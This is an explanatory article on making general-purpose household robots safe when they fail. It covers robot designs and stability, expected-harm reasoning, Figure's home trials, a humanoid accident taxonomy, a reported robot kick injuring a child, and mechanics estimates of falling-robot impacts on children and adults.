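# Designing household robots to be safe while they still fail

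## What home robots are and what "safe while failing" means

A household robot is a machine that does physical work in a home and steers itself at least part of the time. Most of those in use do a single job. Robot vacuum cleaners, for example, have sold in the millions since the early 2000s. They often jam on cables or miss corners, but these failures rarely matter because a flat disc that weighs a few kilograms and stays on the floor can do little harm to a person.

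General-purpose home robots are a newer and much larger kind of machine. They have arms, and their makers want them to fold laundry, load dishwashers, fetch drinks and tidy rooms. A robot that does these chores must reach a kitchen worktop and lift what is on it, so it is about as tall as a child or an adult and weighs 20 to 80 kg. By late 2026 several companies were selling such robots or taking deposits for them, although the robots still failed at a large share of their chores. Developers are trying to make failures rarer, and they also want nobody to get hurt when a robot does fail. "Safe while failing" refers to the second, separate goal.

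### The machines

Some of these robots roll and some walk. Stretch, from the American company Hello Robot, is a mast on a small wheeled base, with one arm that slides up and down the mast and extends outwards. Hello Robot's *Meet Stretch 4* lists the current model as 160 cm tall, with a base 45 cm across. People with severe mobility impairments, including some with quadriplegia, have tried it at home and at work. According to Disabled World's *Stretch 4* (2026), they used a phone to make the robot fetch a drink, close the blinds or help them eat.

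Memo, from the Californian start-up Sunday, also rolls. It has two arms on a column that raises and lowers its upper body. It stays about 1.2 m tall for most tasks and can reach up to 2.1 m. The newsletter The Rundown Robotics and the catalogue Humanoid Guide list it as 1.7 m tall and 77 kg.

A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human body plan, so Memo counts as one despite its wheels. The other humanoids in the table walk on two legs. The Californian company 1X makes NEO, the American company Figure makes Figure 03, and the Chinese company Unitree makes the G1. Fauna Robotics, a New York company, makes Sprout, the smallest of them. Amazon bought Fauna in March 2026, according to Sacra's *Fauna Robotics*.

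| Robot | Height | Weight | Base | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch 4 | 160 cm | 46 kg (33 kg without ballast) | Wheels | On sale at $29,950 |
| Memo | 170 cm, adjustable | 77 kg | Wheels | Not on sale; test programme due in late 2026 |
| NEO | 168 cm | 30 kg | Two legs | Pre-order at $20,000; first deliveries promised for 2026 |
| Figure 03 | 173 cm | 61 kg | Two legs | Figure describes itself as "now moving into the home" |
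| G1 | 132 cm | about 35 kg | Two legs | On sale from $13,500 |
| Sprout | 107 cm | 22.7 kg | Two legs | Launched for researchers, educators and developers |

Height is a poor guide to weight among these six robots. Figure 03 is 5 cm taller than NEO but twice as heavy, and the heaviest of the six moves on wheels.

"Available" can also mislead, because customers can order a robot before it is ready for their homes. In October 2025, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced NEO as a consumer product that would first reach homes in 2026. Customers booked 10,000 of them in five days, but in April 1X said in *NEO Factory* (2026) that the robots then being built would go first to its own staff, partly for testing in homes. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming". Sunday (2026) promised in March that its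 test programme would reach users in the autumn. Stretch 4 is on sale, but Hello Robot's *Buy Stretch 4* carries the notice "We are working towards certifications."

IEEE Spectrum's *Hello Robot Sets the Standard for Practical, Safe Home Robots* (2026) argues that legged humanoids are not ready for industrial or commercial work at scale, and are even further from being ready for homes. This is one journalist's judgement in an article praising a wheeled robot, but there is a real mechanical difference between legged and wheeled robots.

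A robot is statically stable if it stays upright without power. Its centre of mass must lie above the area of floor enclosed by its wheels or feet, and its joints must hold their posture without the motors. Most robots on wide wheeled bases meet both conditions. Sunday states that anyone can cut the power to its robot Memo in any posture and it will not fall or suddenly drop its weight. A dynamically stable robot stays upright only while its motors keep balancing it. Two-legged robots are dynamically stable, and their hips and knees give way without power.

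This complicates the use of the stop button, the oldest safety device in robotics. A protective stop is an automatic or commanded halt intended to bring the robot to a safe state. Cutting the power is enough on Memo, which is statically stable, but it makes a walking robot such as NEO (30 kg) or Figure 03 (61 kg) fall. Statically stable robots can fall too, since a child can pull a tall one over and any wheeled robot can roll off the top of a staircase. Hello Robot (2026) fits Stretch 4 with six laser sensors to detect drops in the floor.

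### Control, faults and failures

A traditional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. In a kitchen, the cups are in a different place every day, so general-purpose home robots depend on learned policies. A learned policy is a neural network, trained on data or in simulation, that turns sensor readings such as camera images and joint angles into movements. The company Sunday gets its data from people who wear a sensor glove while doing chores at home, and it has shipped thousands of these gloves. Engineers don't write the rules a learned policy follows, so they can't find mistakes by reading through those rules and have to learn what the policy does mainly by running it.

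When the policy is not good enough, a person can take over by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot remotely, usually with a headset and hand controllers. 1X's *NEO* offers a "Scheduled Expert Mode", in which a 1X employee remotely supervises the robot through a chore it has not learned. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) includes the caveat "it still needs help" in its headline. Sunday, by contrast, advertises that Memo does not need teleoperation in the customer's home to learn. The safer choice is not clear-cut. A human operator will catch some errors that a policy would make, but operators get tired, see the room only through the robot's cameras, and depend on a network connection that can lag or drop out.

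A fault is a defect or wrong state inside the robot, such as a dead motor or a camera image that the software misreads. A failure is the result that people in the room can observe. If the robot does not finish the job, that is a task failure, whether or not anyone was in danger. If the failure could injure someone or damage property, it is a hazardous failure. One event can be both, and plenty of faults lead to neither, because a second sensor covers for the first or because the policy corrects its grip a moment later. Engineers call the ability to stay safe after a fault, and if possible to keep working, fault tolerance. (People's patience with a clumsy robot is a separate matter, user tolerance.)

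A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a robot body that may fall, a joint that can pinch a finger, or a pan of hot water in the robot's hand. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The pan is the same hazard in an empty kitchen as in a crowded one, but the risk is much higher in the crowded one.

### Reliability and safety

Imagine a robot that folds towels badly. It drops them all day, picks them up, drops them again, and by evening has folded four. Its owner may well send it back, but it has hurt nobody. Now imagine a robot that performs a rehearsed routine without a single error. Every joint follows its planned path to the millimetre, and halfway through, a child walks into the path of an arm and the arm hits her. (A humanoid has already kicked a child.)

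The towel robot is unreliable but safe. The second robot finishes its tasks reliably, but it is unsafe because it did not respond to the child. No component broke, and the motors did what the software commanded. A developer who measures only success rates would miss the problem, because the robot would get full marks.

The two properties overlap. The same fault that makes a gripper drop a towel will make it drop a pan of boiling water, and even the towel is a hazard if it lands on the stairs. So a developer can't dismiss harmless failures as only a matter of customer satisfaction. For each one, someone has to ask what would have happened if the robot had been holding a different object or a different person had been in the room.

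### Expected harm

A simple product organises most of what developers do about this:

expected harm = rate of hazardous faults × chance that a person is in reach × severity of the contact

The three terms are, for short, the fault rate, the exposure and the severity. The fault rate includes only faults that would injure someone in the way. As an invented example, suppose a robot's arm swings too wide once in 500 working hours, and someone is within reach a tenth of the time. The arm then hits a person about once in 5,000 working hours, or once in five years if the robot works 1,000 hours a year. Many families would accept that if the blow left a bruise, but none would if it fractured a skull.

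Strictly, one should calculate the product for each kind of fault and add the results, because a falling robot and a pinching finger differ in all three terms. The terms also depend on one another. A toddler who hangs on the robot's arm causes the fault while within the robot's reach, so exposure averaged over the whole day would be far too low for that fault.

Cutting the fault rate to a tenth has the same arithmetic effect as cutting the exposure to a tenth, but in practice the fault rate is harder to cut. No one can list every situation that can arise in a home, and a learned policy may go wrong in one that nobody thought to test. The policy also keeps changing. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO "grows in abilities with every software update", so a fault rate measured before an update may not hold after it. A software update does not change the robot's weight. Low weight and soft padding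 also help whatever the cause of the fault, including causes that no one has discovered, and an engineer can check them on a test bench in an afternoon.

Developers who can't yet get the fault rate low enough therefore work on exposure and severity. The easiest way to reduce exposure is to run the robot when people are out, and NEO's owners can schedule chores for those times. But Jang and colleagues also advertise that NEO can do chores "while you relax or work nearby", which increases exposure again. Stretch's disabled users can hardly reduce their exposure, since a robot that helps someone eat has to be within reach of their face.

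Other measures limit how badly a robot can hurt someone when it fails. Fauna Robotics keeps Sprout small and light, 1X wraps NEO in a soft polymer lattice and covers its joints, and Sunday trains Memo to do most tasks at half the natural pace of a human. Memo's arms are also compliant, meaning they yield to contact, so a person can push them aside mid-task. Memo's speed limit is in software, so it protects people only while that software works, whereas Sprout's low weight doesn't depend on anything working.

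Reducing the severity of possible injuries can make a robot less useful. Hello Robot liked its earlier Stretch, which was shorter and lighter, but many of the people it builds the robot for sit in powered wheelchairs, with their heads higher off the ground. Co-founder Charlie Kemp told The Robot Report that this "meant that we had to make Stretch a bit bigger". The new model's arm, lift and base also move twice as fast as the previous model's. Softness can also increase exposure. The same outlet reports that Sprout's soft exterior panels encourage physical contact, so the padding that lowers severity probably raises exposure.

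A robot that does little harm when it fails is also easier to improve. In NYU Tandon's *New York's Fauna Robotics Emerges from Stealth with Sprout*, Ludovic Righetti, a New York University professor whose group was among the first to work with Sprout, says the robot gives students the confidence to experiment more boldly. More experiments uncover more faults, so less severe failures now may help lower the fault rate later.

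The product's one serious weakness is that it is an average. Depending on the severity scale, ten thousand bruises and one death can have the same expected harm, though hardly anyone would regard them as equivalent. Developers are also unlikely to see rare deaths during testing. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone in a year of use. A company that tests 100 of them for a year has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no deaths, and will record only some bumps and a lot of broken crockery. If 10,000 of the same robots go into homes, as many as 1X booked in those five days, they will kill one person a year on average. At 100,000, the yearly output 1X is aiming for by the end of 2027, each year's production would add ten deaths a year. Developers therefore also have to consider the worst thing the robot could do, which for a tall, heavy robot in a family home is probably to fall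 on a small child.

### Why a home is harder than a factory

Industrial robots can be far stronger than any home robot and capable of severe injury, yet still injure few people, mostly because factories keep exposure close to zero. A fence surrounds the robot, and opening the gate stops it. Only trained adults go inside, and someone is responsible for keeping the floor clear.

A home offers none of this. The robot works without a fence in the rooms where people live. Figure calls the home "a more complex environment" than the workplaces its robots came from, and Jang and colleagues call it the world's most diverse. Those are sales phrases, but the difficulty is real and affects every term of the product. Toys and cables that trip legs and jam wheels raise the fault rate, as do constant changes in lighting and furniture. Children and pets raise the exposure because they approach the robot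 out of curiosity, from behind or at floor level, where its cameras may not be pointing. Stairs raise the severity because a robot that stumbles at the top can land on someone at the bottom.

Safety training doesn't carry over from factories to homes either. A factory can teach its workers where to stand and which button stops the machine. At home, the owner may have read the manual, but a visiting grandmother hasn't, and a two-year-old can't. Some of Stretch's users couldn't step out of the way even if they were warned in time.

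## How often home robots fail, and how failures hurt people

Figure's humanoids fail at almost half of the chores they start in homes they have never entered. The company announced this result on 17 September 2026 and released its counts and scoring rules, so outsiders can examine it more closely than most claims about home robots. Public information about injuries is much poorer and consists mainly of video clips, news stories and one academic study that sorts accidents into types.

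### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure's chief executive announced that the company had tested its Figure 03 robots in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area (Adcock, 2026). The robots ran a new learned policy called Helix 2.5 and had to tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bedding. Figure had trained the robots on these three chores elsewhere, but it collected no training data in the test homes and kept the test objects out of the chore training. Engineers call this a "zero-shot" test, although only the homes and objects were new to the robots.

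Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copied the counts from Figure's charts:

| Chore | What counted as success | Helix 2.5 | Same model without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
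| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

The last column is for a comparison model that learned the chores from the same data but skipped an earlier stage of training on Index, Figure's dataset of human activity. More than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week, according to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. That earlier stage made the robots almost seven times as likely to finish a chore. (Figure's text puts the comparison model at 9 per cent, and Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, repeats that number, but 35 of 420 is 8.3 per cent.)

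The scoring was strict, and one toy left on the floor made the whole trial a failure. The robot had a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. The 183 failures can therefore include anything from a towel that missed the basket to a person stopping the robot because they thought it was about to do damage. The number of safety interventions would be more useful for judging safety than the 56 per cent.

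Figure ran and scored the test itself. The evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Blind scoring helps make the comparison between the two models fair, but it doesn't affect which homes and chores Figure picked. Adcock posted four hours of video, so outsiders can check some of the work. With 420 trials, chance alone could move the success rate by about five percentage points either way, and probably by more, because trials in the same home share furniture and lighting.

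*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the technology magazine GeekPark (极客公园), collected reactions from unimpressed competitors. The magazine's own reporter thought the 30 homes still looked like well-lit show flats. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon, argued that the results prove robots trained by imitation cannot generalise, since a system that generalises would work in a new place every time. That definition seems too harsh, because it gives no credit for the jump from 8 to 56 per cent. Tony Zhao, who runs Figure's rival Sunday, made the better objection that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation, and these robots failed 183 times. Figure itself cautions, as Salvador notes, that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

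### Other chores and other robots

Toys, towels and bedding are among the easier things in a home. For a wider view, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence on six household chores for the research group Epoch AI. They rated each chore by the best robot of any shape, and counted only work that robots did without human control. This is where things stood in February 2026:

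| Chore | Rating | Evidence behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in new homes, but often not on the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots load dishwashers or wipe counters; none does the whole job |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits | No robot had lifted the bag out of an indoor bin or tied it shut |
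| Watering plants | Significant limits | A Unitree G1 poured water on leaves and on the floor |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Single skills only; no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad |

The laundry and bedroom results come from the American company Physical Intelligence, which began testing in unfamiliar homes well before Figure did. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) called generalisation, not agility, the biggest challenge in robotics. The paper's model, trained on data from about 104 homes, performed nearly as well in new homes as a model that had trained in those same homes.

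Robots succeed much more often at narrower jobs. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4 per cent and no human help. In three months of commercial work, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels, and 99 per cent passed the quality check. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots pick and move goods with success rates above 99 per cent. People have arranged both the folding and the warehouse work around the robots, and the napkins are all alike.

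Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies that make the robots, and each company chose what to count as one attempt. DYNA counted each napkin, while Figure counted a whole chore. Sunday reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1 per cent, but each attempt was a single garment. At that rate, its robot would fold four garments in a row about 96 per cent of the time. Figure's robots had to fold four towels in a row and put them all in a basket. They succeeded 62 per cent of the time, which works out at about 89 per cent per towel. Sunday's rate is still higher, but the gap per item is much smaller than the gap between the reported rates. The two tests also used different robots, fabrics and rooms.

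A few of the failures in the review could hurt people as well as annoy them. For example, someone could slip on water on a kitchen floor. Rivière and Denain worried most about cooking, because a robot often can't undo a mistake at the stove, and the worst mistakes there are dangerous.

### Why long chores fail so often

In January 2026 Figure released a video of a robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* described the task as probably the longest and most complex a humanoid had completed on its own. The robot performed 61 actions in a row in four minutes. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that Figure did not disclose an error rate or how many attempts the robot needed.

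The number of actions matters because small error rates multiply. Suppose each action succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the actions are independent and one mistake ruins the chore. The chance of getting through all 61 is then

0.99^61 ≈ 0.54

so a robot that almost never makes a mistake at any one step still fails at nearly half of its dishwasher loads. At 95 per cent per action it would finish only about 4 per cent of them. To finish 95 per cent, it would have to get each action right about 99.92 per cent of the time.

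Real robots don't quite fit this model. Errors come in clusters, because a dark room or a slippery worktop affects many actions at once. Robots can also correct some of their mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Figure video in which the robot misses the last toy, changes its angle and gets it on the second try. If a robot with a 1 per cent error rate corrected half its errors, its chance of finishing the 61 actions would rise from 54 to about 74 per cent.

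Retrying can raise a robot's success rate, but it does much less for safety. A robot can pick up a dropped toy, but trying again won't undo the burn if it drops a pan of boiling water on someone's foot. Each retry also keeps the robot moving for longer, and a person may walk within reach during that time.

Dangerous errors also become more likely as a robot performs more actions. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 100,000 could injure someone who is in the wrong place. A robot working at the pace of the dishwasher video performs about 600 actions in 40 minutes. If it works that long every day, it will make a dangerous error about every five and a half months on average.

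### Twelve kinds of accident

The most systematic attempt to sort humanoid accidents is by He Wen, a safety researcher at Indiana State University. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, collected 126 events in which a humanoid endangered people near it, and sorted them into twelve types:

| Type of accident | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot falls onto a person | 18 | 14.3% |
| Arm or torso strikes a person | 15 | 11.9% |
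| Robot misreads the scene and moves wrongly | 13 | 10.3% |
| Crush or pinch while handing something over | 12 | 9.5% |
| Robot drops an object or tool | 11 | 8.7% |
| Swinging leg hits a person | 10 | 7.9% |
| Robot and person get in each other's way | 9 | 7.1% |
| Injury from a tool the robot is using | 9 | 7.1% |
| Robot startles a person | 8 | 6.3% |
| Loss of control of a load carried together | 8 | 6.3% |
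| Control or power fault | 7 | 5.6% |
| Mishap while stopping or restarting | 6 | 4.8% |

Falling onto a person was the most common type of event, but there were so few events that the difference between 18 falls and 15 strikes could easily be chance. Only seven events involved control or power faults, so a developer who guarded only against broken parts would miss most of the events. Six happened while the robot was stopping or restarting, which is a reason to doubt that the stop button is always the safe option.

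The shares are not injury rates, so they don't show that one in seven humanoid injuries comes from a falling robot. Wen took 48 of the events from academic papers, 15 from companies' demonstration reports and 63 from online videos, mostly on YouTube. People are more likely to upload a video of a robot crashing to the floor than one of a robot making somebody jump. Robots probably startle people far more often than they fall on them, yet startling makes up only 6.3 per cent of the events. Wen also didn't report how many of the 126 events hurt anyone, or how many hours the robots had been running.

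The sample also doesn't represent home use, because all the events come from industrial tasks such as assembly, inspection and carrying parts. The robots Wen names, such as Atlas and Digit, were built for industry or research, and the people nearby were presumably adults who knew they were working with a robot. Wen and a hired annotator labelled the events and agreed well on the warning signs that came before each accident (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They therefore applied the labels consistently, but that doesn't make the sample representative.

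The table works better as a checklist. A developer can go through the twelve types and ask what the robot would do in each case. Most of the types apply in a home with little change. For example, a robot can pinch a finger while handing over a cup, just as it can with a wrench.

Wen also looked at what happened just before the accidents. In about 73 per cent of them, at least two warning signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. To turn such signs into a running estimate of danger, Wen proposed the formula

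P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m−b)))

Here P is the estimated probability of an accident, m is the number of different kinds of warning sign, and q is the number of signs that have appeared within a short time window. Wen set the other three parameters to a = 1.6, b = 2 and c = 1.2. In a simulated fall onto a person, the robot's foot slips first and P is 0.12. About half a second later, the torso jerks and P rises to 0.46. At 1.12 seconds, the robot's centre of mass drifts sideways and P reaches 0.81.

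These are not measured probabilities. Wen tested the formula only in simulation, and the dataset contains no slips that ended harmlessly, so it can't show how often a slip leads to a fall. The timing is more informative, because if a fall takes about a second to develop, a parent across the room could not catch the robot or pull a child away in time.

A falling robot can also hit people without landing on them. Zhang, a researcher quoted in CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*, had seen humanoids "flail violently" when they lost their balance and called this unsafe for people nearby.

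### The kick in Xinjiang

In early June 2026, a Unitree G1 robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-western China, kicked a kindergarten-age boy in the stomach. The boy had leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick, and he doubled over in pain when its foot hit him. *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) cites a *Shanghai Daily* report that he escaped serious injury. His mother complained that the staff were "slow to react".

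Accounts differ on who or what was controlling the robot. The parents said that staff were operating it and that it was not autonomous, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, which makes it a weak source for a disputed detail. Lim's *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026), in The Asia Business Daily, describes such shows as displays of programmed moves. The subheading of Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026) quotes unnamed engineers as saying that the robot worked "as intended", but the article gives no source for this.

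These accounts may not conflict. An operator could have started the routine by remote control, after which the robot performed the kick from a stored program. Who was responsible and what to fix depend on whether a person or a program controlled the kick. A person steering the robot needed a better view or a faster way to stop it, while a robot running a program needed to detect the boy and interrupt the kick. In either case, the organisers had let small children stand within reach of the robot's legs. A rope barrier would probably have prevented the injury, but few families will put one around a robot at home.

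The reported force of the kick is unreliable. Lim puts it at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10 kg object. Prada, citing Futurism, says the robot's joints can produce over 100 newton-metres of torque, and Lim's number may well be a garbled version of that specification. Torque is the turning force at a joint, whereas the force of a kick depends largely on the leg's speed and weight.

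A G1 had already injured another child in March, Lim reports, when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi Province. At a robot competition in China, another robot left its track and ran into a spectator. In September 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026), a humanoid under test kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand, which shows why a robot should have at least one means of stopping that it cannot kick away.

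All of these incidents happened at public events or during tests, where someone was likely to be filming. If a robot knocks over a toddler in a living room, the public may never find out unless the family or the manufacturer reports it. The lack of well-known injuries in homes is therefore weak evidence that home robots are safe, especially while so few are in use.

### Success rates and danger

A robot's success rate is some evidence of how dangerous it is. A robot that often fails at chores probably has poor perception or a poor grip, and both can hurt people. Its owner will also have to help it more often, which brings the owner within its reach while it is doing something wrong.

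But a high success rate can hide danger, as with the robot that hits a child at the end of an otherwise flawless routine. Under Figure's scoring rules, a robot that brushed against a bystander and then folded all four towels would pass, as long as nobody intervened. People will also give better robots harder jobs. A family that trusts a robot with towels today may trust it with knives and hot pans next year, and may stop watching it. Injuries could then increase even as the robot's success rate improves.

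The most useful figures would be falls, unintended contacts and safety interventions per hour of operation, along with how much of that time people were within reach. None of the companies selling or testing humanoids for homes appears to publish its falls per hour. Reports on factory pilots omit this figure too. Salvador summarises the figures BMW released for a ten-month trial of Figure 02: about 1,250 operating hours, more than 90,000 parts moved and a role in building over 30,000 cars. They don't include how often the robot fell, and they would be of limited use for a home because BMW had put up extra barriers and partitions.

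Trials that measure how often a robot succeeds at tasks are too short to show how often it falls. Under Figure's time limits, the 420 trials of Helix 2.5 lasted at most about 72 hours in total. If the robot fell once every 1,000 hours on average, the chance of seeing at least one fall in that time would be about 7 per cent, so a test without falls would be weak evidence of safety. Yet 10,000 such robots, each working 1,000 hours a year, would fall about 10,000 times a year. If a small child were within reach in one fall in a hundred, about 100 falls a year would happen next to a child. How many of those children would be badly hurt depends on the robot's weight, how fast it falls and which part of the child it hits.

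## What a falling or striking robot does to an adult or a child

No developer of a home humanoid appears to have published a test of its robot falling onto a crash-test dummy, so any estimate of the harm has to draw on basic mechanics, crash tests of other robots, and hospital records of injuries from falling furniture. This evidence suggests that a small humanoid toppling against a standing child would probably do little direct harm, but that even a small one could kill a child lying on the floor.

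### A robot as a falling rod

The simplest model of a toppling robot is a uniform rod of mass m and length L whose feet stay in place. Its centre of mass starts at height L/2 and ends up on the floor, so gravity supplies the energy

E = mgL/2

where g is 9.81 m/s². All of this energy goes into rotation. A rod that turns about one end has a moment of inertia of mL²/3, so

½ × (mL²/3) × ω² = mgL/2

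and the angular speed ω comes out as √(3g/L). The robot's head is a distance L from its feet, so it reaches the floor at

v = ωL = √(3gL)

A ball dropped from the same height would hit the ground at only √(2gL). The head of the rod hits faster because the rest of the rod pulls it down.

A person under the head of a falling robot takes only part of the robot's weight. If the robot topples like a uniform rod pivoting at its feet, its head strikes like a loose object with a third of the robot's mass, called the effective mass. The head of NEO (30 kg, 1.68 m) would therefore hit the floor at 7.0 m/s with 247 J of energy, like a 10 kg weight dropped from 2.5 m. The head of Sprout (22.7 kg, 1.07 m) would hit it at 5.6 m/s with 119 J.

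A standing child interrupts the fall. If the top of the robot hits a head at height h, the robot's centre of mass has dropped by only (L − h)/2, and the formulas become

E = mg(L − h)/2 and v = √(3g(L − h))

For a child 1 m tall, roughly a three- or four-year-old, this makes a large difference:

| Robot | Effective mass at the head | On reaching the floor | On reaching the head of a standing child |
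|---|---|---|---|
| Sprout | 7.6 kg | 119 J, 5.6 m/s | 8 J, 1.4 m/s |
| G1 | 11.7 kg | 227 J, 6.2 m/s | 55 J, 3.1 m/s |
| NEO | 10 kg | 247 J, 7.0 m/s | 100 J, 4.5 m/s |
| Figure 03 | 20.3 kg | 518 J, 7.1 m/s | 218 J, 4.6 m/s |

Sprout has about half as much energy as NEO when it hits the floor, but less than a tenth as much when it hits the child's head. It is only 7 cm taller than the child, so it has hardly begun to fall when it touches her. The last column shows a worst case for each robot. NEO's head hits the child's only if she is standing about 1.35 m from its feet. If she is closer, a lower part of its body hits her earlier in the fall, when it is moving more slowly.

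A robot's short height doesn't protect a child who is on the floor. If her head is 20 cm above the ground, a falling Sprout hits it with about 97 J instead of 8 J, and a falling NEO with about 218 J. Toddlers spend a lot of time on the floor, and a robot that stumbles into a child may knock her down before it lands on her.

Adults are at risk too, mainly when they are sitting or lying down. A falling NEO would hit the head of a person in a wheelchair, about 1.25 m above the floor, at 3.6 m/s with up to 63 J. Sprout couldn't reach their head. A robot falling against a standing adult of its own height would push them more than strike them, but even a push can injure a frail person. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) records that a humanoid collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu and injured them.

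The rod model leaves out several things that would soften a real fall. A robot's legs bend, which lowers its centre of mass before the head comes down. Its motors can brake the joints as they fold, and padding spreads the impact over a longer time. The model also leaves out the robot's walking speed, the weight of anything it is carrying, and the extra drop if it falls down a staircase, all of which could make the fall worse. It fits wheeled robots badly because many of them, like Stretch 4 with its ballast, carry their weight low.

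### How engineers judge an injury

Car-safety engineers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 0 (no injury) to 6 (fatal). Level 3 is a "serious" injury. Engineers measure the accelerations and forces inside a crash-test dummy, then use accident and laboratory data to convert them into a probability of injury.

For the head, they usually use the head injury criterion, or HIC:

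HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a dt ]^2.5 }

Here a is the acceleration of the head in multiples of g, and the integral runs from time t₁ to t₂, in seconds. The HIC is the highest result over all windows up to a maximum length, usually 15 or 36 milliseconds. If the head undergoes a constant 100 g for 10 milliseconds, the HIC is 0.01 × 100^2.5 = 1,000. At 50 g for the same time it is only 177, because the exponent of 2.5 gives much more weight to high accelerations than to low ones.

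On the scale that European car testers use for adults, a head injury criterion (HIC) of 650 means a 5 per cent chance of a serious head injury, and 1,000 means a 20 per cent chance. For a small child, a HIC of about 500, calculated over 15 milliseconds, means a 5 per cent chance.

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) works poorly for many robot accidents. A robot that slowly presses a head against a wall hardly accelerates it, so the HIC stays near zero even if the skull breaks. Engineers therefore also measure peak force, which predicts broken bones, and how far a blow compresses the chest. For narrow edges and corners, they measure pressure, which is force divided by contact area, because these shapes can hurt or cut at forces that would be harmless from a flat surface.

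### Crash tests with heavy robots and adult dummies

The German Aerospace Center began testing robots at a car crash-test centre in the 2000s. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes how the researchers drove a 14 kg robot arm into an adult dummy at up to 2 m/s, then ran industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg into a simplified dummy head. At 2 m/s, even the largest robot had at most about a 0.15 per cent chance of causing a serious head injury, although the researchers had expected weight to matter a great deal. At 3.7 m/s, its Head Injury Criterion (HIC) value was 246 and the chance was 3.6 per cent.

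Their explanation treats the robot and the head as two masses with a spring between them. The peak force is

F = v × √(K × m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H))

where v is the speed at impact, K is the stiffness of the contact, m_R is the robot's effective mass and m_H is the mass of the head. If the robot is much heavier than the head, m_R almost cancels out and F approaches v√(K × m_H). Being hit by an enormous robot at walking speed is then about as bad as walking into a wall. An effective mass of 17 kg already produces 90 per cent of the maximum force on an adult head.

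A child's head is lighter, so the force starts to level off at lower robot weights. With a 2.7 kg head, NEO would produce 89 per cent of the maximum force and Sprout 86 per cent. Halving NEO's weight would lower the force by only about 9 per cent, if the head is free to move and the speed stays the same.

If the head is against the floor, it can't move away and the formula becomes F = v√(K × m_R). The force then keeps growing with the robot's weight, and halving the weight lowers it by 29 per cent. Haddadin and colleagues simulated this for an adult's forehead at 2 m/s. The 14 kg arm, with an effective mass of about 4 kg, pressed with 3.5 kN and did not break the bone. The 54 kg robot, with an effective mass of about 12 kg, pressed with 6.9 kN and broke it. The head of a falling NEO has a similar effective mass, about 10 kg, and would hit at more than three times that speed.

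In drop tests with cadaver heads, impacts below 50 J usually caused no fracture. Impacts of 50 to 100 J cracked the skull, those of 100 to 200 J caused complicated fractures, and those above 200 J also tore blood vessels. The child lying under Sprout (97 J) would be near the top of the second range, and the child under NEO (218 J) would be in the last. The comparison is much less alarming for a standing child, because her head is free to move and absorbs only part of the energy. If only her 2.7 kg head resisted NEO, it would absorb about 21 of the 100 J. Haddadin and colleagues warn that cadaver data vary widely and don't apply to children or elderly people, whose bones may well break at lower energies.

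The tests also showed that a robot can't soften a hard blow by detecting it. The force on the head peaked and faded within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the motors could remove a useful amount of energy from the arm, so even an ideally fast sensor made no difference to the injury measures. In slow clamping, however, the arm had time to detect the contact and back off, and in simulation it did so before the force reached the 660 N that can break an upper jaw.

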